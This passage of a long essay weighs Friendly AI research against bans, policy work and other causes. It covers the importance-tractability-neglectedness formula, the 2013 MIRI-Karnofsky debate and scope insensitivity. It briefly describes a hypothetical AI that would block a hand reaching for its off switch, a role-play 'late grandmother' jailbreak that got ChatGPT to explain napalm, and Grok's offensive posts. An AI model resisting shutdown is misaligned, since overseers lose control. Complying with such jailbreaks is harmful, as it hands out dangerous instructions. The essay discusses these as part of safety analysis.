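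This approach assumes that people stay in charge. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will remain a normal technology, people probably will, and no special solution is needed. If superintelligence is possible and would take over, institutions can secure the future only by indefinitely preventing anyone from building it.

Lasting indefinitely is a demanding standard for a ban. A ban with a 1% chance of collapse each year has an even chance of failing within 69 years. If institutions improve so much that this yearly chance steadily falls, halving every 50 years, the ban has about a 49% chance of lasting forever. Steady improvement could therefore make a permanent ban possible, while a fixed level of enforcement could not, though Thorstad's doubts about wisdom and unity also apply to this improvement.

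The most worrying way to prevent superintelligence would be through tyranny. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the world might settle into a stable global totalitarianism that stopped scientific progress, although he thought it unlikely. A government that could prevent every secret AI project for centuries could probably also prevent its own removal, however badly it governed. A ban that covers only large data centres requires much less control over people's lives, but it works only as long as building superintelligence requires them.

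Each solution is crucial under some assumptions and not under others. The table leaves out how likely the assumptions are.

| Assumptions about the world | Crucial solution |
|---|---|
| Somebody will build superintelligence whatever governments do, and today's researchers can make it Friendly in time | Friendly AI |
| Machines can plan without acting, people can check the plans, and governments can stop others from building agents | Tool AI, together with controls on agents |
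| Scanning a brain is possible before dangerous AI arrives, and copied people keep their values | Whole brain emulation |
| Friendly AI is too hard for today's researchers but not for much cleverer people, and a worldwide halt can last for decades | A halt followed by human enhancement, then Friendly AI |
| A year or two of extra safety research would make superintelligence safe, and the leading developers can afford to wait that long | A short slowdown to finish the work on Friendly AI |
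| Friendly AI is harder than it is for humanity to grow up by itself, and a ban can last indefinitely | A permanent ban and better institutions |
| Superintelligence is very distant, or people will stay in charge of it without special effort | None of the AI solutions; ordinary institutions and safeguards against the other dangers |

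## Estimating what more work on Friendly AI would change

Even if Friendly AI is the crucial solution, a donor may do more good by giving to something else. The research may already have all the people it can use, or it may be so hard that another million dollars makes no visible difference. The donor needs to estimate how much good the next dollar would do.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

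Karnofsky devised the usual method for making such estimates in about 2013, as part of his work for GiveWell. Its users judge how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how far extra effort would go towards solving it) and how neglected it is. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the method into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains how to apply it. The organisation advises people who want to do good with their careers. The formula is a product of three fractions:

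good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars).

These are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The terms in the middle cancel, which leaves the good done by an extra dollar.

Extra work on a larger problem can easily do less good than extra work on a smaller one. According to 80,000 Hours, cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so ending cancer would do about three times as much good as ending malaria. The spending and tractability figures below are invented.

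| | Cancer | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's ill health | 8% | 2.7% |
| Share of the problem that doubled spending would solve | 10% | 20% |
| Present spending per year | $200 billion | $4 billion |
| Increase from an extra $1 billion | 0.5% | 25% |
| Share of the problem that the extra $1 billion solves | 0.05% | 5% |
| Resulting fall in the world's ill health | 0.004% | 0.135% |

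The extra billion does about 34 times as much good against malaria as against cancer, because malaria is a third as important but twice as tractable and fifty times as neglected.

A problem can also be huge and neglected but a poor choice because it is too hard to solve. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two-thirds of ill health. Very few institutes study its causes, partly because many scientists think it is too hard to stop. People who doubt the value of Friendly AI research often think that problem is too hard as well.

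Suppose that solving Friendly AI would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and that 1,000 people work on it. If doubling their number would solve 10% of the problem, each extra person lowers the risk by 0.10 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001 percentage points. If doubling would solve only 0.1% of the problem, each extra person lowers it by a hundredth as much. The researchers can be roughly counted, but estimating tractability, the share of the problem that doubling would solve, means predicting the results of research that nobody has done. 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score.

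Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns generally diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. One more researcher in a field of 1,000 would then achieve a tenth as much as one more in a field of 100. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Friendly AI may be an exception to diminishing returns, because a nearly finished safety method could be worth little, in which case the people who finish it would add more than those who began it.

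### Karnofsky's reply to Muehlhauser

Karnofsky made the marginal objection in 2012, before the formula existed. Muehlhauser had argued that AI was the most important existential risk. Karnofsky replied that this showed how beneficial it would be to deal with AI well (importance), but not how likely a donor was to be able to help (tractability).

Karnofsky also thought donors could not judge the Singularity Institute until they knew its goal. It might be trying to build a Friendly AI, to develop a theory of Friendliness that other builders could use, or to reduce the risks from AI by any means available. Many objections do not apply to this last, broader mission, since the Institute could drop a plan that turned out badly. But Karnofsky argued that it gives donors less to check, so they need stronger evidence that the organisation is exceptionally good. He wanted them to compare the Institute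 with every charity that asks for money, not only with others working on AI.

More work can do harm. Karnofsky believed that the Institute's approach to building AI was more dangerous than ordinary software development. If he was right, an extra dollar spent on that approach would have done more harm than good, however important and neglected the problem was. Muehlhauser answered that finding out which approach was safest was part of the work.

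Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what sort of organisation would pass his test, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money in the meantime. Saving is a real alternative when the danger is decades away, but a much weaker one if superintelligence could arrive within a year or two. Donors who waited until the 2020s had far more groups to choose from, though they also had to compete with much richer funders to support the best ones.

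### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI's research was likely to affect how AI turned out, and whether MIRI was trying to attract the right people. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript and a list of their disagreements that all five had approved.

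Yudkowsky said that builders must design an AI for safety from the ground up. They could add some parts made elsewhere, such as a well-understood vision system, but he was much more pessimistic about making a finished AI Friendly afterwards. He expected only 10% of the work to go into getting the goal right, and the rest into building the other parts of the machine so that the goal survived as the machine improved itself.

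His reason was that a machine can correct a false belief, such as that things fall upwards, when its predictions fail. But nothing it observes will show it that its goal is slightly wrong. Testing might not reveal the error either. He imagined an AI that aims to produce smiles and at first can do so only by making people happy. It passes 10,000 tests, but once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers the universe with them.

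Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", because a machine that capable would need a less brittle picture of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could distinguish smiling from happiness, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal because they had seen only its behaviour. Yudkowsky also considered it a requirement to build safety in from the beginning, whereas Steinhardt saw a trade-off. He argued that the more technical safety work people do, the later in development they can add safety. Building it in from the beginning needs the least technical work but much more persuasion, because somebody has to convince the builders.

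Amodei thought the disagreement depended on transparency, meaning how easily people can see what is happening inside an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But he predicted that developers would first look for methods that worked, then try to understand them, and use them even if they couldn't.

That forecast has held up well. Developers built powerful neural networks first and added most of the safety training afterwards. Yudkowsky was wrong about the technology, though. He thought neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt had to tell him that they were "the hottest thing around". Amodei now runs one of the companies that build AI this way, and 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* quotes him as saying, "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." Developers rejected Yudkowsky's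 advice, but that does not show whether safety training added later will work on a superintelligence.

Amodei and Steinhardt did better when they judged it fairly plausible that people would build a machine that simply answered questions in ordinary English. Yudkowsky thought a version without goals might take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Chatbots arrived within a decade, though it is debatable whether they lack goals, and their makers have since turned them into agents.

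### Whether early theory would still apply

Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the deep problems of Friendly AI, but he wanted them to wait until better AI could help, because the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky feared that by then AI would be developing too fast, and that a machine able to help might not be safe to use.

MIRI was working on the "Löbian obstacle", a problem in logic about how a machine can trust a rewritten version of itself that reasons the same way. Steinhardt was surprised to learn that Yudkowsky did not think this problem was necessarily an obstacle to real AI. Yudkowsky valued it because he could state it precisely enough for other people to start working on it. He believed he had to solve perhaps half a problem before he could hand it to anyone else. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English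 would be enough, since academics are trained to make problems precise.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt tried this with a problem Yudkowsky posed: how to design a machine that pursues a goal but doesn't stop people from turning it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks a signal every thousand steps and stops when the signal changes. Yudkowsky objected that if the machine could see a hand reaching for the switch, it would block the hand, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. Steinhardt agreed that this was the harder problem, but thought researchers needed to solve several others before they could make progress on it.

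MIRI's theory advanced when Scott Garrabrant, one of its researchers, developed logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. MIRI counted it as serious progress on at least two of its big open problems. It was harder to say what difference this would make to an actual AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of Karnofsky's work at GiveWell, spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for MIRI's theoretical research, and felt that their drafts did not capture MIRI's views very well. Today's neural networks contain no goal or set of rules in a form that MIRI's theorems could easily describe.

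Researchers can now run experiments on capable AI systems, as Karnofsky wanted, so one more researcher can probably learn more in a year than someone working from pure theory could in 2013. But Yudkowsky's worry about speed also looks sound. Steinhardt expected that AIs below human level would not have a huge effect on the development of later ones, but METR thinks AI is already the main reason for the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If Christiano is right about the timing, people may not have long to experiment safely.

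Practical work on learning goals from people has had the most obvious use. In 2013, Steinhardt said companies would have a strong incentive to solve this problem, but when Yudkowsky asked, he didn't know of anyone working on it, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues published a way to train an AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, and developers later used it to make chatbots helpful. This method doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who had pointed out that people can be fooled into approving of things.

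### One team or an open field

Yudkowsky summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it", since civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem. Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself. He wanted Friendly AI to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics checking one another's ideas.

Yudkowsky said publishing work on Friendly AI would be much more attractive if he could imagine everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI without somebody having built a dangerous one five years earlier. If 90% of the work is building AI to an unusually high standard, publishing it also helps people who don't care about the other 10%. Muehlhauser admitted that the opposite worry, about how a non-profit could finish before the rest of the world, was "quite a reasonable objection".

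They also disagreed about what other people could contribute. Yudkowsky complained that newcomers who proposed designs for Friendly AI, unlike experts in computer security, rarely tried to work out how their own ideas would fail. Karnofsky thought any field looked like this before talented people took it seriously. He and Amodei expected that people would rally around safety fairly easily once they recognised a danger. Yudkowsky thought politicians could understand threats up to about the level of engineered viruses, but not the threat from AI.

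Karnofsky's prediction about the field was the better one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written by Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and others in 2016, presented the subject to ordinary machine-learning researchers. It included the problem of systems that face conditions unlike those they were trained in, which is similar to Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces. Hundreds of AI scientists signed the 2023 warning about extinction, and members of Congress have since written bills on frontier AI. Yudkowsky's doubts about politicians now look too strong, and MIRI itself spends much of its effort persuading them. Karnofsky had also hoped that people would agree not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, but there is no such agreement on superintelligence.

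Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which became the field's biggest funder, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Amodei worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. The outcome mixes the two plans. There is an open field of safety research, but a few private companies build the most advanced systems and keep some of the most relevant evidence to themselves.

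### Whether alignment work is succeeding

80,000 Hours explains that a neural network consists of trillions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. When the network produces an output the developers want, the training process adjusts the numbers to make similar outputs more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. The developers then watch how the system behaves and correct the problems they notice.

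This works well enough to produce assistants that usually do as people ask, but it sometimes fails spectacularly. In July 2025 the AI model Grok praised Adolf Hitler as a godlike figure in posts on the social network X. Over the next 16 hours, it described fantasies of sexually assaulting several public figures. Nobody at xAI, the company that built Grok, wanted this result, but its engineers had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims because the company's owner, Elon Musk, had grown frustrated with answers he considered "woke". They had also told it to match the tone of the person it was answering, which could make an ugly conversation worse.

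Users can cause failures too. 80,000 Hours describes a trick that could get ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm as a bedtime story: the user told it to play their late grandmother, who had worked in a napalm factory. Both cases are failures of aimability, because the systems did things their developers didn't intend. They are poor evidence about takeover, since neither system resisted correction. But they do show that developers still discover some consequences of their instructions only after release, which would be disastrous with a superintelligence.

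Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from its mid-2026 models as low, which is more reassuring about the present. But the risk could be low because the models have good goals or because their abilities are limited, and only the first would show that alignment work had succeeded.

Forecasts range from Amodei's confidence that people can build AI safely to MIRI's expectation of extinction unless governments intervene. Michael Dickens, who writes about comparing charities, put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in 2025 and did not expect alignment researchers to find a way to prevent it. The essay *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* now includes a note in which its author says alignment research seems less tractable than it did, and policy more tractable.

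These are mostly opinions about the size of the risk, but the value of more work depends on how much it would change that risk. Two people can both put the risk at 50% while one thinks another thousand researchers would cut it to 30% and the other thinks 49%. Extra work is likely to matter most when success is uncertain but achievable. If alignment is easy, companies will probably solve it while trying to sell reliable products, and if it is centuries beyond present ability, doubling the number of researchers will not be enough. The evidence from current systems does not clearly favour either extreme, which is a reason to keep funding the research but not to expect any particular reduction in risk.

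### How crowded the field is

The first draft of *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* counted 100 to 200 people doing full-time technical research on AI safety and projected fewer than 1,000 a few years later. 80,000 Hours now estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. If returns are logarithmic, growth from 150 researchers to 1,000 cuts the value of adding another to about a seventh, unless the work has become more tractable or more important. It may well have become both, since researchers now have real systems to study and superintelligence looks closer.

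AI alignment and control is still a small field by most standards. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI, so there may be about one person working on alignment and control for every ten making AI more capable. That ratio is close to the upper limit that Yudkowsky predicted in 2001. Preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours, and climate change receives about 500 times as much.

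The count also depends on which work is included. 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI of every kind, and its estimate for alignment and control is a tenth of that limit. Either figure is usable, but an estimate that counts only alignment researchers should include only the good that solving alignment would do. Combining the importance of the broad problem with the neglectedness of the narrow one would make the work look up to ten times better than it is.

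### Research or policy

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but until recently it was mostly thinking of machines whose goals conflict with human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a wider set of AI problems. Power-seeking AI is still first on the current list, followed by extreme concentration of power and then engineered pandemics. Extreme concentration of power covers a superintelligence that faithfully serves a tyrant, so the list is now closer to Yudkowsky's original idea than a list about misalignment alone would be. Only a handful of people work on AI-enabled power grabs.

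The list ranks problems but does not compare technical and policy work as responses to them. The organisation recommends careers in both. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd, according to Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview, says that AI risk is more than an alignment challenge for technical researchers and compares it to an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

Dickens considers misaligned AI the largest existential risk, and favours policy and advocacy over technical research because he thinks they are much more neglected. In 2025 his favourite tax-deductible charity was PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress to support halting frontier AI. He said he did not expect a pause to happen and called it a bad plan, but less bad than the others he had heard.

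He applied the same reasoning to animals. If an AI aligned with people has an 80% chance of being good for animals, there is still a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Work on that problem gets far less than a fifth of the money AI safety gets, so the next dollar might do more good there, even though misalignment is the bigger risk. He kept his focus on misalignment because the kinds of advocacy he preferred were also badly underfunded.

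Grants give his claim about neglect some support. In 2025, Coefficient Giving appears to have made 158 grants from its fund for advanced AI, three of them apparently for policy work. American tax law may partly explain this, because donors cannot deduct gifts to the organisations with the most freedom to lobby. But in a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, Dickens argued that whether a group does research or advocacy matters more than its tax status, because some charities that accept deductible gifts also campaign.

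80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when others are ignoring a problem for bad reasons. From the world's point of view, a tax rule is a bad reason for funders to avoid advocacy, but they have a better one if they avoid it because most campaigns fail or provoke opposition.

The choice also depends on how much time is left. Suppose the transition risk starts at 30%, 1,000 researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk each year, and another 100 people could either join them or campaign for a one-year delay. If superintelligence is three years away, the risk will fall to 25.7% without the extra 100 people. As researchers, they would at best raise the yearly reduction to 5.5%, which lowers the final risk by a further 0.4 percentage points. A one-year delay, with research continuing, would lower it by 1.3 points. The campaign is therefore the better choice if its chance of success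 is above about 31%, or about 16% if crowding halves what the new researchers add.

If ten years are left, having a tenth more researchers adds about one year of research, as much as a one-year delay that is certain to happen. If twenty years are left, it adds about two years, which is more than any one-year delay could add. This helps explain why it was reasonable to favour research in 2013 and why many of the same people now favour policy, even if they have not changed their minds about how hard Friendly AI is.

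These comparisons ignore differences between people. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. One reader welcomed MIRI's turn to policy in 2024 but wondered whether staff recruited largely for their technical knowledge had the skills for it. A donor can follow the general ranking, but if a gifted alignment researcher became a mediocre lobbyist, the lost research could matter more than the added lobbying.

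## Using intuitive care as evidence of what matters

Comparing an extra alignment researcher with an extra lobbyist assumes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point matters a great deal. Nobody has measured how much it matters. People believe it does because they care about what extinction would destroy, and that care is based on intuition, an immediate sense that something is good or bad.

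The case for Friendly AI uses intuition as evidence of what people value, such as a stranger's life, but not of how much they value it. It uses multiplication for that, because ten thousand deaths can feel only slightly worse than one thousand.

Valuing lives by feeling rather than by number can greatly change how much a project seems to be worth. Suppose that a person's feeling grows by one unit whenever the number of lives rises tenfold (an invented scale), so that saving 10 people counts as 1, saving 100 as 2, and saving all 8 billion as about 9.9. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone is then worth about 0.01, a hundredth as much as saving ten people for certain. If every life counts equally, the project is worth 8 million lives in expectation, or 800,000 times as much as saving the ten.

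### Yudkowsky's case for multiplying

Yudkowsky made the argument in a 2008 essay called "Circular Altruism", which he later revised as *Feeling Moral*. He asks readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option, although the gamble saves 450 lives on average. When he describes the same options as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most people take the gamble. Their preference changes with the wording, even though the same lives are at stake. He advises readers to ignore the feeling and "just shut up and multiply".

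Yudkowsky assumes that the last life saved is worth as much as the first, but counting lives equally is not enough in at least one case. If the 500 were the last people on Earth, saving 400 for certain would probably be better, because the gamble has a 10% chance of ending humanity. Multiplying gives the right answer only when the calculation includes everything at stake, which in a case of extinction may include everyone who would have lived later.

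Paul Gowder objected that this reasoning also depends on intuition. Yudkowsky agreed in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), writing that there is nothing else to argue from and that a mind without intuitions would be no wiser than a rock. But he distinguished intuitions about what to aim for from intuitions about how to achieve it, and thought the second kind much less reliable. In one experiment, two Israeli psychologists asked people to contribute to treatment for either a group of eight sick children or one child from the group. The treatment cost the same in both cases, but people gave far more for the single child.

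Taken at face value, this would mean that rescuing one child is worth less when seven others are rescued too. Yudkowsky asks why the billion or more other children in the world don't already reduce the value of helping this one. He finds it easier to believe that a single child holds people's attention better than eight do, and that the brain does not multiply the value of saving one child by the number of children saved.

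He also argues that people who ignore numbers fail by their own standards. Someone with $100 might spend $20 on each of five projects that save 5,000 people each, or all of it on one project that saves 50,000. If saving 5,000 people feels as worthwhile as saving 50,000, this person may well choose the five small projects and save half as many people. So anyone who would rather save 50,000 people than 25,000 has a reason to pay attention to the numbers.

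This does not show that 50,000 lives are worth exactly twice as much as 25,000. On the invented scale above, saving more lives is also always better, but each additional life adds less. To get strict proportion, Yudkowsky needs a further claim, which he also makes, that the value of saving a life here does not depend on how many people are alive elsewhere. If that is true, every life adds the same amount. The claim is plausible, but it is an intuition about value, so arithmetic alone can't establish it.

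A reader made a similar point in the essay's Less Wrong discussion, *The Intuitions Behind Utilitarianism*. The reader suggested that Yudkowsky had one intuition in favor of warm feelings and another in favor of mathematical proportion, and was merely announcing that the second was stronger. Yudkowsky replied that his only simple intuition was a wish to save as many lives as possible, and that the rest was reasoning about how to do that with limited resources. His reply works well for a donor who makes many choices over a lifetime, because the results add up. It is less decisive for a single gamble on the whole future, where there may be no second try.

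### Whether small harms add up to large ones

Yudkowsky also applies multiplication to very different harms. In *Feeling Moral* he argues that if a hiccup is bad at all, some number of hiccups must be worse than one person being torn apart by sharks. His original example compared specks of dust in people's eyes with fifty years of torture, and many readers rejected the conclusion. One wrote that tiny pains spread across a vast number of people do not add up to one person's agony.

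Another reader showed what that refusal implies. Suppose that the total badness of dust specks approaches a limit of 10 units as more people get one, and that torturing one person for fifty years is 10,000 units bad. Then no number of specks can outweigh the torture. But surely torturing a trillion people for 49 years is worse than torturing one person for 50, so the limit for 49 years of torture must be above 10,000. If the pain is gradually reduced from 49 years of torture to a speck, the limit must fall below 10,000 at some point. Enough cases of a pain just above that point would outweigh the fifty years of torture, but no number of cases of a slightly milder pain could. Critics must accept this sharp line or find a way to avoid it.

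The case for Friendly AI mostly compares deaths with deaths and ruined lives with ruined lives. Even someone who refuses to add up hiccups can add these up, so the case does not depend on who wins this argument. *Scope-sensitive ethics* similarly separates concern for scale from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It treats that concern as the core intuition behind utilitarianism but gives reasons to doubt the full theory. One is that concepts learned from limited experience may give strange results at extremes, which is also a reason for care when reasoning about a future of trillions of lives.

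Another argument for adding things up avoids asking how an onlooker feels. In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Karnofsky points out that people will happily drive three miles for a nice day at the beach, although the drive carries more than a one-in-100-million chance of death. They are not obviously foolish to do so, which suggests that the day at the beach is better for each of them than removing a risk of that size. If 100 million people each had to choose between the beach and removing a one-in-100-million risk of death, they would all prefer the beach, and on average one would die. Enough days at the beach can therefore outweigh a death, by the judgement of the people affected.

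Karnofsky wrote this as a dialogue between two versions of himself and said that he was "genuinely conflicted". His utilitarian side defends the method only for some decisions, especially good acts that most people consider optional, such as giving to charity. Choosing between Friendly AI and malaria nets is one such decision. But the argument depends on the preferences of the people affected, and people who may never exist have no preferences, so it doesn't settle whether they count.

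### The bird study and its critics

The best-known evidence that feelings don't scale with the size of a problem comes from a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, which Yudkowsky described in *Scope Insensitivity* (2007). The researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Each group heard a different number of birds.

| Birds saved | Payment offered | Payment per bird |
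|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by a tenth. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how that image makes them feel. The image is the same for all three groups. Another is that people pay whatever it takes to feel they have done their duty, and that amount doesn't depend on the birds. To distinguish between these explanations, a reader suggested giving people a fixed sum that has to go to charity and asking how to spend it. They could no longer get a warm glow from giving up their own money, so any remaining indifference to numbers would need another explanation.

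Readers also offered more charitable interpretations. One pointed out that a person who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000. Limited money explains why nobody in the third group offered $8,000, which is 4 cents a bird, but it hardly explains an increase of only $8. The same reader suggested, more plausibly, that people may offer what they consider a fair share of a public project. Fifty dollars from one household in ten might be plenty, and covering the ponds might cost about the same however many birds would have landed in them.

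Environmental economists who defend such surveys have criticised the questionnaire's wording, which also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. A respondent who cared mainly about the species' survival would have considered any of these losses small, and had little reason to pay much more to prevent the largest. No respondent saw all three numbers, so no individual contradicted themselves.

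These are good reasons not to rest the case on the bird study, but other studies in Yudkowsky's essay are harder to explain away. When researchers raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another study, a programme to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees won far more support when their camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. The number of lives saved was the same, so fair shares and household budgets do not obviously explain the difference. People apparently responded to the proportion of the camp saved.

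Feelings respond to scale, but only weakly, and they sometimes respond to the wrong quantity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay believed that this insensitivity to scale shrinks a lot, but doesn't disappear, when people's own profits are at stake. That would suggest people can handle large numbers better when they have a reason to.

### Acting without the feeling

In *On caring* (2014), Nate Soares writes that his internal "care-o-meter" was built for about 150 people and cannot register billions. Saving the world would probably feel about as good to him as saving one person. He compares caring to courage. Brave people act even though they feel afraid, and people who care about the world can act on the true size of its problems without feeling it. He thinks famous altruists have learned not to rely on their feelings, which are no stronger than other people's.

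His main example is Daniel, a student who hears about an oil spill. Daniel imagines finding one oily bird on a beach and decides that he would spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to. Thousands of birds need washing, so he multiplies and finds that saving them all is worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000 to him. He then thinks about hunger, war and the future of humanity, and realises that by the same method he cares about these far more than he could ever pay for.

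Daniel ends up giving the birds nothing. He still thinks each one is worth $3, but he can't spare the $3 when people are dying and the money could help them. The bird study measured how much people would pay, which confuses what something is worth to a person with what they should spend on it. These differ because spending also depends on what else the money could do. So caring intensely about the long-term future does not by itself justify a donation to Friendly AI research. Daniel would first have to compare that research with everything else he cares about.

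Soares assumes, without argument, that Daniel's feeling about one bird is accurate and only his feeling about thousands is wrong. Someone could assume the opposite.

### Multiplying or dividing

In the Less Wrong post "Shut Up and Divide?", Wei Dai noticed the same inconsistency as Yudkowsky but resolved it by lowering concern for individuals instead of raising concern for humanity. Dai argued that if a person feels little about humanity as a whole, their concern for any one random stranger should be tiny. Dai reported that this had worked, and described losing all interest in news about a stranger's possible wrongful conviction, which absorbed other Less Wrong readers.

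The two methods give very different answers when applied to the bird figures. Multiplying the first group's 4 cents a bird values 200,000 birds at $8,000, while dividing the third group's $88 values 2,000 birds at 88 cents. Both answers are consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one. Dai returned to the argument in *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022), saying that too many people trusted the foundations of effective altruism (EA) without having heard it. Dai claimed only that people are confused and should be uncertain, not that dividing is right.

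Several readers tried to show that multiplying is the better direction. One argued that human concern evolved in groups of at most a few hundred, so people should trust it at that scale and extend it to larger groups. Another replied that the same reasoning would apply to the taste for sweet food, which also evolved in different conditions, yet nobody concludes that they should drink as much corn syrup as possible. Dai added that early humans also raided neighbouring tribes, so it is unclear why compassion for one's own group should scale up but contempt for outsiders should not.

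Another reader appealed to people's desires about their own desires. This reader often did not want to help strangers but wished they did, and had no matching wish to care less. That asymmetry is real for anyone who feels the same way. But the reader admitted that when arguing for effective altruism, they usually appealed to people's occasional wish to help strangers and ignored their much more common lack of interest.

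Another reader thought that we care about friends because we know them well enough to see their valuable qualities. Strangers presumably have similar qualities we haven't seen, so our indifference to them is a kind of ignorance. Dai doubted that affection works this way, because fathers care about children they have never met, and some married couples care less about each other as the years pass. Dai and this reader also disagreed about whether they would instinctively run past a drowning stranger to save an acquaintance slightly further away. The reader would do it for at least 90% of the people they knew, which Dai had not expected.

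Finally, Dai imagined a machine that could make people care much more about humanity in total, make them care much less about strangers, or leave them as they were. Dai doubted that most people would choose to care more. An opponent expected most people to refuse the machine because altering one's brain is frightening, but was confident that almost nobody would choose to care less. If that is right, dividing has little support, but people may still not endorse multiplying all the way to 8 billion.

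Another reason to prefer multiplying is that the result of dividing depends on which group a person starts with. The survey's three groups give 4 cents, 0.39 cents and 0.044 cents for the same bird. Multiplying avoids this problem by starting from one bird, but it has a similar one, because people's feelings about one individual depend on whether it is their own child, a colleague or somebody in a distant country. Multiplying makes a person's concern proportional to numbers, but it doesn't determine how much they should care about each stranger.

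That size does not matter for comparing ways to help strangers. Suppose one project saves 1,000 people on average and another saves ten. The first is a hundred times better whether a stranger's life is worth a million dollars to the donor or a millionth of a cent. Dividing lowers both values by the same factor, so it changes only how much the donor should give up for either. Dai's argument therefore challenges the idea that people ought to devote their lives to the long-term future, but it does not change how the charities rank, provided that the donor gives the same weight to everyone they might help.

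### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

That condition may fail if some of the people are not yet born. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live good lives for millions of years.

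Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in experiments, published in 2019, on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They changed the smaller catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people, to make recovery more believable. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, says Parfit was right about most people, who saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% and everyone dying. Fewer than a quarter of the British participants who answered the basic version found extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they saw the greater difference between 80% and everyone dying.

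With a population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Participants who chose the first step picked the larger number of deaths, so their answer does not show scope insensitivity. They and Parfit disagree about which lives should be counted, and telling people to multiply does not settle that.

Schubert and colleagues then changed the question to learn why people answered as they did. When they asked about zebras instead of humans, a little under half of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. The share was similar when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing them. It rose to about half when the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they told them that humanity would otherwise enjoy a very long and far better future.

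The infertility result suggests that thinking about billions of violent deaths distracts people from the future. The reminder has a similar effect, so the original answer was probably partly an oversight. But about half of the participants kept their view after the reminder, and it would be presumptuous to treat all of them as careless. The last version shows that many people value the future for how good it will be. This fits the case for Friendly AI, which promises a splendid future, but it also means that survival alone may not be what they want.

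Schubert and colleagues also surveyed a small group of people already interested in reducing existential risk, and a large majority of them found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version. The survey cannot show whether long reflection changed their minds or the subject attracts people who already think that way.

Parfit's answer requires only a modest concern for future people. In his January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said that causing a life to exist was less valuable than saving one, but not ten times less. Suppose creating a life is worth a fifth as much as saving one. The last step kills 4.8 billion fewer people than the first, so it is worse if it also prevents more than 24 billion future lives. At today's birth rate, a recovered humanity would produce that many people in about two centuries. The majority's answer holds only if the multiplier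 is close to zero or the future is short. Karnofsky doubted that people should compare saved and created lives with a multiplier at all.

### Whose values the intuitions reveal

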